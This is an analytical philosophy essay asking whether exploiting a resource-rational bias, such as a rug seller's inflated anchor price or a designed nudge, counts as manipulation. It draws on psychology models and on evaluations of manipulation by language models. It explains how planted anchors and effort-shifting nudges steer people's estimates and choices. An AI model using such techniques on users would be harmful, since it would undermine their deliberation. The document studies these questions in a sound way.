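# Is it manipulation to exploit a bias that is rational?

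## Why rational biases make manipulation hard to define

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that differs from both honest argument and force. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, partly because some of the mental shortcuts that manipulators exploit may be sensible to have. For example, a stallholder has a machine-made rug that he would gladly sell for $100. When a customer who knows little about rugs asks the price, he says $3,000. He does not expect to get that much, but he wants the figure to raise her estimate of the rug's value. She does not believe the rug is worth $3,000. Before he spoke, she would have guessed $200, but when she works out what to offer a minute later, she guesses $260.

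Psychologists call a number like his an anchor, meaning a number that someone has in mind when they start an estimate and that pulls the final estimate towards it. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the opening offer and the value of the final agreement. Ambitious openings also caused more negotiations to collapse and left the people who received them less satisfied. In two further experiments, anger drove both effects. So opening at $3,000 risks losing the customer, but if the customer stays to haggle, it will probably raise the final price.

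The persuader is the person, firm or AI system that does the influencing, and the target is the person being influenced. It seems natural to say that this persuader manipulated his target, and at least one philosopher agrees. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, includes a seller who sets a high asking price as a cognitive anchor in a list of examples of manipulation. Cohen's seller keeps his price short of outrageous, but he uses the same method.

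### What manipulation gets past

Writers usually introduce manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, the persuader offers reasons and evidence for the target to weigh, as when a seller turns a rug over to show a buyer the knots. In coercion, he uses threats or force to close off her alternatives, as when he blocks the exit until she pays. The seller who uses an anchor does neither, since he leaves her options unchanged and tells her nothing about the rug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

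Defining manipulation as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is too broad. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview offers no argument and makes no threat, and few people would call the suit manipulative. A definition has to separate manipulation from harmless influences like this one. According to Cohen, the most popular proposal, which goes back to Lawrence Stern, is that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the Bypass or Subvert View. He takes the rational capacities to be those that let people revise their beliefs in line with logic, judge their options against their own beliefs and values, adjust to new information, and act on the result.

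An influence bypasses a person's rational capacities if they play no part in what happens. Gorin borrows a case in which a dean who wants a professor to be more industrious hires psychologists to brainwash her into new values. Subversion is subtler, because the target does reason, but her reasoning fails to do its job. Gorin's example is a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that the doctor thinks is futile. Nine in ten patients survive it. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that one in ten does not, and she decides that it is too risky. By her own values she should have gone ahead, since she wants anything that might prolong her life. Gorin writes that it is plausibly irrational to decide based on the wording of a statistic rather than its substance, so the doctor has kept the patient's rational capacities from fulfilling their function. Gorin goes on to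 reject the Bypass or Subvert View for other reasons, but the case shows that the view handles biases through an easily missed inference, from the fact that the doctor exploited a bias to the conclusion that the patient fell short of rationality.

Researchers who test AI systems have built the same inference into their definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) counts an output as manipulative if it is likely to sway people by exploiting biases and heuristics (decision shortcuts), or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. It also acknowledges that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on that framework for experiments with 10,101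 participants. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, and they count exploiting a heuristic or a bias as one way to do it. *CogManip* (2026), a collection of test conversations for language models, similarly defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. None of these definitions depends on whether the bias was a reasonable one for the target to have.

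Manipulation can also be defined without reference to the target's rationality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a common expert usage in which manipulation means influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. But defining manipulation as covert influence has its own difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and guilt trips look manipulative but are rarely hidden.

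### Bayes' rule and biases

Whether the rug buyer reasoned badly depends on what counts as reasoning well. The usual standard for learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. A reasoner starts with prior probabilities, considers how likely the new evidence would be under each possibility, and adjusts her probabilities accordingly. The resulting probabilities are her posterior.

Suppose the buyer cannot tell a handmade rug, worth $600, from a machine-made one, worth $100, and knows that about 20 in every 100 rugs at such markets are handmade. Her best estimate of the rug's worth is then 0.2 × $600 + 0.8 × $100, which is $200. Now suppose that an ordinary seller asks $450, and that 80 percent of handmade rugs carry a price that high but only 20 percent of machine-made ones do. Of 100 rugs, 16 are handmade with a high price (80 percent of 20) and another 16 are machine-made with a high price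 (20 percent of 80). Half of the high-priced rugs are handmade, so her probability should go from 20 to 50 percent:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Her estimate should rise to $350. There is nothing suspect about being moved by a price as such, because prices often carry information.

The $3,000 opening price is different. Neither kind of rug is worth close to that much, and a seller who opens that high would presumably do so whichever kind he was selling. If he is equally likely to name that price for either kind, it is no evidence of which one he has. Her posterior should then equal her prior, and her estimate should stay at $200, which is $60 less than the estimate she actually makes.

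One buyer's $60 might be a slip, but a bias is a gap of this kind that occurs systematically. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use the word for systematic deviations from logic, from probability theory and from the rule of maximizing expected utility (choosing whatever has the best outcome on average, weighted by probability). The anchoring bias is among the best known. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1974 experiment, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was higher when the wheel had given a high number, even though the number was irrelevant to the answer.

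*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) describes later findings about anchoring. In one set of studies, people who knew a lot about the quantity in question were immune, so a rug dealer might have been unaffected by the $3,000. Raising an anchor that is already unrealistic adds less to the bias than raising a realistic one by the same amount, which suggests that the seller would have gained little by saying $6,000.

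### Three claims that cannot all be true

A Bayesian calculation with two kinds of rug fits on a napkin. Real situations do not. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues note that to reason exactly through a single everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take more computations than a person can perform in a lifetime. They and others therefore judge a way of thinking by whether it is resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best available trade-off between the quality of a judgment and the cost of reaching it, and they argue that anchoring can pass. Put that beside the Bypass or Subvert View and the rug seller, and there are three claims, each with something going for it:

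- (A) An influence is manipulation only if it works through a departure from rationality in the target.
- (B) Acting on a resource-rational bias is not a departure from rationality.
- (C) A seller who plants a false anchor to raise a buyer's estimate manipulates her.

They conflict as follows.

1. By C, the seller manipulates the buyer.
2. So, by A, his influence works through some departure from rationality on her part.
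3. The only thing in her that it works through is her tendency to stay too close to an anchor. He has not lied about the rug, frightened her or worn her down.
4. Suppose that this tendency is resource-rational. Then, by B, acting on it is not a departure from rationality.
5. So his influence does and does not work through a departure from rationality.

Any two of the claims can stand if the third goes.

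Step 4 makes a factual assumption that is open to doubt. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues defend an account of adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop when more thought is not worth the effort. But when Petrowsky and colleagues tested rival explanations side by side in bargaining, a different mechanism, selective accessibility, accounted for the pull of first offers on counteroffers. In selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, as when a buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 starts to notice the oak floors. So the rug buyer's anchoring might not be resource-rational. The puzzle would remain even if this example failed, because it needs only one bias that is resource-rational and that a persuader can exploit.

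A more serious worry is that "rationality" means different things in A and B. If A is about ideal reasoning and B is about reasoning within human limits, they don't contradict each other. This seems right, but then anyone who holds A has to say which kind of rationality they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about theories on which manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons. There are objective, subjective, procedural and ecological notions of reason, among others, and it is difficult to evaluate a theory without knowing which one it uses.

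Klenk (2024) discusses a related case in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. People often judge by what they recognize, without conscious deliberation, and Klenk points out that this is rational when recognition correlates with what they want to know. He concludes that a persuader who triggers such a shortcut need not be manipulating anyone. That is persuasive for his case, where the shortcut leads people in the right direction. But the rug seller has picked a number unrelated to the rug's worth, so he has arranged for the buyer's shortcut to fail, even though using it may be as sensible as ever.

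There are five main ways out:

- Deny C: the buyer responded rationally, so whatever else the seller did, he did not manipulate her.
- Reject B: the right standard is a reasoner with unlimited time and computing power, who would have stayed at $200.
- Refine B: the right standard is the way of forming estimates that would serve the buyer best, with the mind she has, if she knew what this seller was doing.
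- Replace A with a test of consent: the seller manipulates her if she would not agree to his method once she understood it.
- Drop A and look at the persuader: the seller manipulates her because of how and why he picked the number, however well she reasons.

### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

Some people will feel that the seller did little wrong, because everyone knows that stallholders inflate their prices and $60 is not a lot of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question of which influences are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is immoral, and Cohen makes the same distinction. These reasons bear on the evaluation question, so they are not grounds for denying C.

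Whether an act is manipulation is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where she has hidden a bomb. This seems both manipulative and justified. Some philosophers would say that the manipulation is still wrong in one respect, but that saving lives outweighs it. Others presume that manipulation is wrong but allow that in some cases, such as a feint in sport, it isn't wrong at all. Haggling may be like the feint. If so, the seller manipulated the buyer without wronging her, but the puzzle remains, because A, B and C are all about what counts as manipulation.

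In practice people treat the two questions as one, sometimes on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. They hold that manipulation always does a "process harm" because it fails to respect the target's deliberation, whether or not she ends up worse off. If the rug seller's trick is manipulation, then on their definition a chatbot that used it would harm the user. By contrast, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a $60 overestimate is unlikely to qualify.

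Theorists disagree about how far a definition of manipulation should reflect moral feeling. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, says a theorist can either treat the common disapproval of manipulation as a fact that any good account must explain, or use the word as a plain description and leave the moral analysis for afterwards. The choice affects which examples count as evidence. Calling the interview suit manipulative seems odd partly because the word sounds like an accusation and wearing the suit is blameless.

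Separating the two questions also affects how much support A has. Gorin traces the appeal of the Bypass or Subvert View to its fit with a wide range of cases and to a moral argument: manipulation is suspect, while rational persuasion is exemplary and engages people's reason, so manipulation must get around it. Once the questions are separated, the moral argument looks weak, because two kinds of influence can differ in moral standing even if both engage reason. A then has to rest mostly on how well it fits cases, including the seller's anchor.

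## How a bias can be the best use of limited thinking

Claim B was that someone who acts on a resource-rational bias has not departed from rationality. This is a problem for the usual definitions of manipulation only if some real bias is resource-rational and being resource-rational is enough for being rational. Mathematics and experiments can help us investigate whether such biases exist, but whether they count as rational is a philosophical question. The psychologists who developed the idea of resource rationality have answered it in two ways.

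### The best heuristic a mind can run

Lieder and Griffiths define resource rationality by comparing heuristics. A heuristic here is any procedure that a given brain can carry out to reach a judgment or a decision. Its benefit is the utility of the result, meaning how good it is for the person to end up with that judgment. Its cost is whatever else she could have done with the same time and attention. The resource-rational heuristic has the largest expected benefit minus expected cost:

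h* = the h in H that maximizes E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

H is the set of heuristics her brain can run, E is the probability-weighted average, and u is utility. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), how much mental capacity it occupies (ρ), and how much a unit of that capacity is worth to her per unit of time (λ). If her brain cannot apply Bayes' rule to hundreds of variables, that procedure is not in H, and failing to use it does not make her less rational.

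Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this equation in advance, so people usually already have a simple rule when they face a decision. Nobody has to solve the equation in their head, which would itself take a lot of thinking. A resource-rational heuristic is therefore a policy for forming judgments, which people apply without working out each time whether it suits the case.

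This first definition picks the heuristic that is best for the environment as it really is. But people know only part of what their environment is like, and having a separate heuristic for every situation would be too expensive. So Lieder and Griffiths relax the definition:

h* = the h in H that maximizes the average, over environments given i, of (E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)])

The new term, i, is the information she has about her environment from her own experience, other people's experience and evolution. The outer average covers every environment she might be in, each weighted by its probability given i. So the best heuristic for her to have can still do badly in the environment she is actually in.

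This matters for manipulation because a persuader can change the target's environment without changing what she knows about it. Suppose that shopkeepers in a buyer's home town ask for roughly what they will accept, so starting from the asking price serves her well. If she then visits a market where sellers ask for thirty times what they will accept, the heuristic is still as good as before relative to her information, at least until she learns how those sellers set prices. Ecological rationality, the related claim that simple heuristics do well because they fit natural environments, likewise doesn't show that they do well in an environment a persuader has changed.

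### Why it pays to stop adjusting early

In anchoring, a person starts from a number and adjusts away from it. Lieder and his co-authors modeled the adjustment. In their model, someone estimating a quantity has a sense of how plausible different values are. She begins at the anchor and considers a small random change, up or down. If the new value is more plausible, she moves to it. If it is less plausible, she moves with a probability equal to the ratio of its plausibility to the current value's, so she accepts a value half as plausible half of the time. Then she considers another change.

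Statisticians use this procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to approximate calculations that are too large to do exactly. If she kept going long enough, the anchor would stop affecting her answer, and her chance of ending on any value would equal the probability she gives it.

But she shouldn't keep going for that long. After t adjustments, her average remaining bias is no more than

(a − x) × r^t

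where a is the anchor, x is the correct value, and r is the fraction of the gap that survives each adjustment. The error shrinks geometrically, by a constant proportion each time, which means that early adjustments remove a lot of it and later ones remove very little. Meanwhile every adjustment takes about the same amount of time, so the cost of thinking grows in a straight line.

Treat the bound as the actual gap, and write D for the starting gap, c for the cost of a unit of error and γ for the cost of an adjustment. Her total cost is then

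c × D × r^t + γ × t

One more adjustment removes a fraction 1 − r of whatever gap is left. It is worth making only if

c × (1 − r) × (remaining gap) > γ

The left side falls with each adjustment and the right side stays the same, so at some point she should stop. Unless thinking takes no time or effort, part of the gap will remain when she does, and that remaining part is the anchoring bias.

Lieder and his co-authors do not claim that the brain runs this particular algorithm. Any method that improves an estimate step by step will give a similar result if each step improves it less than the last.

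The model's rule for when people stop adjusting is important for persuasion. In earlier models, by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich and by Joseph Simmons and colleagues, people stop once their estimate seems plausible enough. In this one, a person does not check how far she has left to go. Her policy sets the number of adjustments to whatever gives the best trade-off on average across the mix of estimation problems in her environment.

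### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the model's randomness. Suppose the right estimate is 100, and each adjustment the target makes removes 20 percent of the remaining gap. Each unit of error lowers her payoff by 1, and each adjustment lowers it by 2. She usually starts at 120, but a persuader can plant a starting point of 160.

| Adjustments | Error from 20 away | Total cost | Error from 60 away | Total cost |
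|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 38.4 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 16.2 | 24.6 | 32.6 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 17.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 8.1 | 26.1 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 4.1 | 28.1 |

Four adjustments are best from her usual start. They leave an error of 8.2 and a total cost of 16.2. A fifth would remove another 1.6 units of error but cost 2.

When the persuader supplies the distant starting point, the person estimating doesn't know that it is unusually far off, so she makes the same four adjustments. Her error is then 24.6 and her total cost is 32.6. If she had known the distance, she would have made nine adjustments, for an error of 8.1 and a total cost of 26.1.

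The planted start therefore adds 16.4 to her loss. Having further to go accounts for 9.9 of this, and she would have lost that much even if she had known the distance, assuming she had no better place to start. The other 6.5 comes from not knowing that she would do better to think for longer in this case.

Always making nine adjustments, in case someone is trying to mislead her, would be a bad policy unless such people were common. If 5 in every 100 starts are planted and she cannot tell which, her average loss is 17.0 with four adjustments and 21.0 with nine. Four remains the best fixed number until about 11 in every 100 starts are planted, when she should switch to five. So she might know that people plant misleading numbers and still be right to make only four adjustments.

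### Small samples and extreme outcomes

Researchers have defended other biases in the same way. Suppose one option pays off in 70 percent of rounds and another in the remaining 30 percent. Choosing the first option every time wins most often, but people tend to choose it about 70 percent of the time. This habit, called probability matching, lowers their success rate from 70 percent to 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

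In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues suggested that people match probabilities because they decide by imagining how things might turn out. If someone imagines a single round and picks whichever option wins in it, she will match probabilities exactly. If she imagines three rounds and goes with the majority, her success rate rises, but only to 61 percent. If imagining a round takes one second and acting takes three, she wins 14.5 times per 100 seconds when she imagines one round before each choice, and 10.2 times when she imagines three.

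Lieder and Griffiths report that one sample is best whenever acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, and that more samples become worthwhile as the stakes rise. This agrees with experiments in which people moved from matching towards always choosing the better option as the payments grew.

Someone who decides by imagining a few possible outcomes will often overlook rare disasters. If a house has a 1 percent chance of catching fire and its owner imagines three futures in proportion to their probability, there is a 97 percent chance that none of them includes a fire. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu (2018) suggest that people with limited attention may decide better if they give extreme outcomes a disproportionate share of it, because those outcomes matter most to the decision. But this also leads people to overestimate how often such outcomes happen, which may be part of why they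 fear flying and buy lottery tickets. An insurance salesman who describes a fire in vivid detail is presumably relying on the same tendency, which a homeowner may be better off having.

### Whether people stop where they should

These arguments establish that a resource-rational mind would have biases, but the evidence is uneven on whether people's actual biases are of the kind and size that such a mind would have.

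Lieder and his co-authors compared their model with published experiments on anchoring. In one, by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated 15 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, after seeing either a low anchor or a high one. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 48 percent of the gap between the anchors, and the fitted model gave 53 percent. In another, Epley and Gilovich asked some participants to remember eight letters while estimating. Those participants adjusted by 72 percent of the distance from the anchor to the right answer, while participants with nothing to memorize adjusted by 101 percent. The model gave 83 and 102 percent.

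The model fits the data well, but the researchers estimated its penalty for each adjustment from the same data. In the memory experiment, the estimated penalty was 4.58 percent of the penalty for error for people who were memorizing letters and 0.003 percent for people who weren't, a roughly 1,500-fold difference. When the penalty can vary that much, a good fit mainly shows that people's adjustments would be optimal for some penalty on thinking. Lieder and Griffiths accept that this is not enough to show that a heuristic is truly resource-rational. They write that it has to be optimal given the limits people really have, which are hard to measure.

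An anchor's effect also depends on how people decide when to stop adjusting. An experiment by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker used the last three digits of business students' phone numbers, plus 400, as anchors for estimating the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. The students' average estimates rose in a straight line as the anchor went from around 500 to around 1,300, as they would if people made a fixed number of adjustments. At the highest anchor, however, the model predicted a later year than the students' average, which fits the earlier finding that unrealistic anchors have diminishing effects. If people keep adjusting for longer when an anchor is absurd, a persuader would gain less from a distant anchor than the table above suggests.

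A better test is to set the penalties for time and error and see whether people respond. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, ran two such experiments. They controlled what participants knew about the quantity, varied the two penalties independently, and let participants refine an estimate for as long as they liked. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters had given it to them.

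The experiments are decent evidence that people weigh the time and effort of thinking against the consequences of being wrong, but weaker evidence that they strike the best balance. This is because someone who always made half as many adjustments as she should would still make fewer when time was more valuable and more when errors were more serious.

Some research on other tasks has compared people directly with the optimum. In work on planning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, and they agreed with the optimal strategy about 55 percent of the time. But when people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they seem to gather too much evidence before they answer. So people may often be close to the best trade-off, and when they miss it, they may sometimes be thinking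 too much.

### Why payments and warnings often fail

The anchors that matter for manipulation are the ones somebody else provides, and these are harder to explain as a good use of limited thinking. If people stop adjusting because more thought isn't worth the effort, then paying them for accuracy or warning them about the bias should make them adjust further. This works when people generate their own anchors, such as starting from 100°C to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. But in most experiments with provided anchors, payments and warnings did little or nothing. Epley and Gilovich concluded that provided anchors bias people through some mechanism other than adjustment.

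Lieder and his co-authors answer with a finding by Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010). People who know little about a quantity often can't tell whether an anchor is too high or too low, so many of their extra adjustments go the wrong way. When Simmons and colleagues told participants which way to adjust, paying them for accuracy did make them adjust further from provided anchors. Lieder and his co-authors also found that people were much less certain about the quantities used with provided anchors. With that uncertainty included, their model predicted that people would adjust 44 percent of the distance whether or not they were paid. It also predicted that warnings would have less than half the effect they have with self-generated anchors, and Lieder and his co-authors suggest that a small experiment could easily miss this effect.

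This reply defends adjustment fairly well, but the model fits the data only roughly. For the experiment by Simmons and colleagues, the model implied that payment would reduce anchoring by 42 percent, but the actual reduction was 8 percent. Fitting the model also required assuming that payment raised the number of adjustments from 5 to 1,000.

The reply does not fit the rug buyer well either, because she knows that $3,000 is too high. Simmons and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring more when the anchor is implausibly extreme. If her bias comes from a sensible decision to stop thinking, it should shrink when more money is at stake. If it did not, we would have reason to doubt that her anchoring is resource-rational.

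### What the critics dispute

Several commentaries published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's paper were critical. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that the claim of optimality risks being empty, because how a brain works constrains everything it does. Where the claim has content, they think it is often false. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and hundreds of people have died taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths had suggested that irrational beliefs survive mainly where they have little effect on important decisions, but this can't explain fatal mistakes.

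Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs worry that Lieder and Griffiths's framework does not restrict what a researcher may count as a limit. Lieder and Griffiths appeal to limited time in one area, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third. With enough choice, a researcher can find a limit that makes almost any behavior look optimal. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford add that researchers measure both performance and cost in different ways, and are unsure whether models based on a few mental samples optimize a trade-off between the two. A bias could therefore count as resource-rational or wasteful depending on how researchers measure cost.

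Lieder and Griffiths concede part of this. They warn that careless assumptions about cognitive limits could make irrational behavior look rational, and they recommend judging a model by how well it predicts results it was not built to explain.

Limits on thinking also seem to be the wrong sort of explanation for some biases. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues point to a 1975 study in which people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report about newly found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that he was not. Believers who accepted the report became more convinced of his divinity. A shortage of time or attention might explain why someone adjusts a belief too little in response to evidence, but it is much harder to see how it would make her adjust it in the opposite direction. B would therefore do little to defend a persuader who exploited this reaction.

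Other critics ask why being resource-rational should make anyone rational. Christopher Kalbach accuses Lieder and Griffiths of deriving an "ought" from an "is", since the fact that evolution gave people certain capacities doesn't show that they reason well when they use them. Matteo Colombo asks where the standard gets its authority. There are well-known arguments for obeying the laws of probability, such as the argument that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but it isn't obvious that any of them support resource rationality. He also asks how close to the optimum a person must come to count as rational, given that Lieder and Griffiths don't expect anyone to reach it exactly.

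Lieder and Griffiths are inconsistent about whether resource rationality is a standard for judging how people think. They first say that it is a method for building models and was not designed as "a new standard of normativity" for assessing human judgments. Later in the same paper they call it a more realistic normative standard and propose to redefine "cognitive bias" as a violation of it. They come closest to reconciling these positions when they say that a resource-rational heuristic can serve as a standard only once someone has established people's limits empirically, which nobody has yet done for most biases.

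So a defender of B can't simply cite the psychologists, but she can still argue for B directly. In the illustration, a person who made twelve adjustments from her usual start would cut her error from 8.2 to 1.4, but her total cost would rise from 16.2 to 25.4. It would be strange to call her irrational for stopping earlier when the extra thinking would leave her worse off. An opponent can reply that this makes stopping early prudent, but that it can still produce beliefs that the evidence does not support.

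### Policies, occasions and beliefs

Both sides of that exchange could be right, because "rational" can describe different things:

- **A policy** is rational if it does best on average across the situations a person can expect to meet, given her limits and her information.
- **The use of a policy on one occasion** is rational if nothing she can readily notice at the time gives her good reason to depart from it.
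- **A belief** is rational, in the most demanding sense, if it is accurate, meaning that it matches what her evidence supports.

Lieder and his co-authors explain that resource rationality evaluates the policy people use to reach conclusions. The measure is how useful those conclusions are for later decisions, averaged over the problems in their environment. Someone can therefore follow an excellent policy and still end up with a poor belief, as the target does when the planted starting point leaves her 24.6 away from the right estimate.

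If another customer whispers to a buyer that this seller always asks for thirty times what he will take, it would be careless of her to make only her usual number of adjustments. People do seem to respond to some such cues. In one experiment, anchors given to participants had no effect when they were unrelated in meaning to the quantity being estimated, and in another they had no effect when participants found them implausible. But spotting a bad anchor and finding a better one both take knowledge and effort.

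It therefore matters whether people choose their anchors sensibly, which Lieder and his co-authors call "still an open question". They defend how people adjust from an anchor, but offer only tentative arguments that people start from a sensible one. In ordinary conversation, people usually mention numbers that are relevant, and using a number already in mind saves the effort of searching for another. A provided anchor may also be better than one's own guess. Without an anchor, people put Attila's defeat at around 950, when the correct year was 451, so most of the anchors in that experiment were closer to the truth than people's own guesses.

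The rug buyer can't rely much on the first of these arguments, because a stallholder who names a price is not trying to be helpful. She has a better case on grounds of effort. When the seller said $3,000, she had not yet worked out her own estimate of $200, so she started from his price and moved 98 percent of the way to $200. Starting from his price was a mistake on that occasion, however good her policy, if she could have produced her own figure without effort, but it may not have been if producing one would have taken real work.

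B is most plausible as a claim about policies. It holds as a claim about a particular occasion only if the target has missed nothing she could easily have noticed. It is false as a claim about accuracy, because a resource-rational bias still produces systematic errors.

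## The view that a rational response cannot be manipulated

One way to resolve the conflict is to deny C. If the rug buyer formed her estimate as well as someone with her mind and information could, then she responded rationally. Anyone who thinks manipulation works through a departure from rationality should conclude that the seller did not manipulate her.

This need not excuse the seller. Suppose someone tampers with a thermometer so that it reads ten degrees too low, and a woman who trusts it goes out in a heavy coat. He has wronged her, even though her reasoning was fine. A person who denies C can likewise say that the rug seller may have been unfair or even dishonest without having manipulated anyone.

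The view also keeps us from calling too many things manipulation. Every menu lists some dish first, and people with little time will respond to the order. If exploiting any bias were manipulation, a restaurant that put its most profitable dish at the top would be manipulating its customers. Denying C gives us a reason to say that the restaurant usually isn't manipulating them.

On this view, how much apparent manipulation is real depends on how often people respond to it rationally. Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with nudges. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing options or changing the incentives much. For example, an employer nudges workers to save by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out.

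### Defaults and frames as advice

Critics of nudging often call it manipulative because it bypasses people's reasoning. Many of its defenders agree that it does, but reply that this is unavoidable, since people who are not nudged into saving will drift into not saving. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the shared premise that nudging bypasses reasoning. He argues roughly as follows.

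1. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action or a belief. A mental process is reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their force, even if it is fast and unconscious.
2. People who set a default or make an option prominent usually do so because they think it is a good choice, and other people tend to take it that way.
3. So a default is implicit testimony about which option somebody recommends.
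4. A recommendation from someone who is likely to know is evidence, and it is rational to respond to evidence.
5. So a person who goes along with a default is usually responding to a reason, and the nudge has not bypassed her reasoning.

Some evidence supports step 2. In an experiment by Craig McKenzie and colleagues, people who saw one of two options presented as the default were more likely to say they had chosen what the experimenters wanted.

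Levy also reinterprets a study of lung specialists. When researchers asked whether they would order a CT scan for a particular patient, 54 percent said yes. When the researchers said that the scan was already on order, 71 percent let it stand. The researchers attributed the difference to a bias, because they thought that only clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

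Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats frames, meaning different wordings of the same facts, in the same way. He argues that if a frame is implicit testimony, a rational person will change her preferences in response to it. This casts doubt on the usual verdict about Gorin's doctor, who put his patient off a treatment by telling her that one in ten patients does not survive it. A doctor who stresses the deaths is probably against the treatment. This doctor was, so his patient learned his real opinion. She may still have given it too much weight, because it did not reflect her values.

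This does not make every nudge acceptable. Levy thinks that a bad default gives people a bad reason and undermines their autonomy much as a lie does. He could say the same about the rug seller's $3,000. But under A, all that matters is whether the target departed from rationality, and someone who believes a plausible lie has not done so.

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt also concludes that nudging is compatible with rational agency, but his argument rests on how well people's ways of deciding fit their environment, not on how much computation deciding takes. As Douglas explains in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Schmidt counts a way of deciding as rational to the extent that it reliably helps a person achieve her ends in a given type of environment. If people tend to take whatever food they notice first, a cafeteria that puts healthy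 food at eye level makes this habit more rational for anyone who wants to be healthy.

By the same standard, a persuader can make a habit less rational by creating an environment in which it fails. Whether the rug seller did this depends on whether we count the buyer's environment as shops in general or as stalls like the seller's. Schmidt's account is therefore a better defense of helpful nudges than of the seller.

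### Making some facts easier to learn

Levy's argument holds only if people treat a nudge as a message. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) describes how a nudge could work on a resource-rational person who reads no message into it.

In their model, a person decides by carrying out a series of mental operations, such as working out how an option would turn out in some situation. As in the model of anchoring, she stops when another operation is not worth the effort, then picks the option with the highest expected value. A nudge makes some operations easier, as when a shop prints calorie counts in large type. This changes which operations are worth carrying out, so a person who re-optimizes may learn different things and choose differently.

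The designer of a nudge starts with a goal and looks for the changes in required effort that best achieve it. The goal could be to make a person's choice as good as possible, to get the best balance between the quality of the choice and the effort of making it, or to make her as likely as possible to take one particular action.

Callaway and colleagues tested nudges designed to strike the best balance between the quality of people's choices and the effort of making them. They had 150 people choose repeatedly among six gambles. Each gamble paid a different amount depending on whether the computer drew a blue, green or yellow ball, and participants could see how many of the 100 balls were each color. Some of the 18 possible payoffs were visible from the start. Participants could uncover each of the others with one to four clicks, and each click lost them a point. The clicks stood in for mental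 effort, which researchers cannot normally observe.

Uncovering every payoff in a problem would have cost 36 points on average, and the researchers reduced this by six points in every problem. In half of the problems, they chose the reductions with an algorithm that took the true payoffs into account. In the other half, they took two points off the cost of uncovering each of three randomly chosen payoffs.

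| Average points per problem | Random reductions | Optimized reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

So people made better choices with less effort when the algorithm determined which facts were easy to learn. This doesn't establish that they searched optimally, since even a poor searcher would benefit if the most useful facts were easier to find. But in the model, the person is fully rational. She makes the best use of her limited effort both before and after the nudge, which only changes the problem she has to solve.

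A persuader with worse motives could use the same method. Callaway and colleagues note that if the goal is to produce a particular action, the best nudge makes it easy to learn whatever favors that action or counts against the alternatives.

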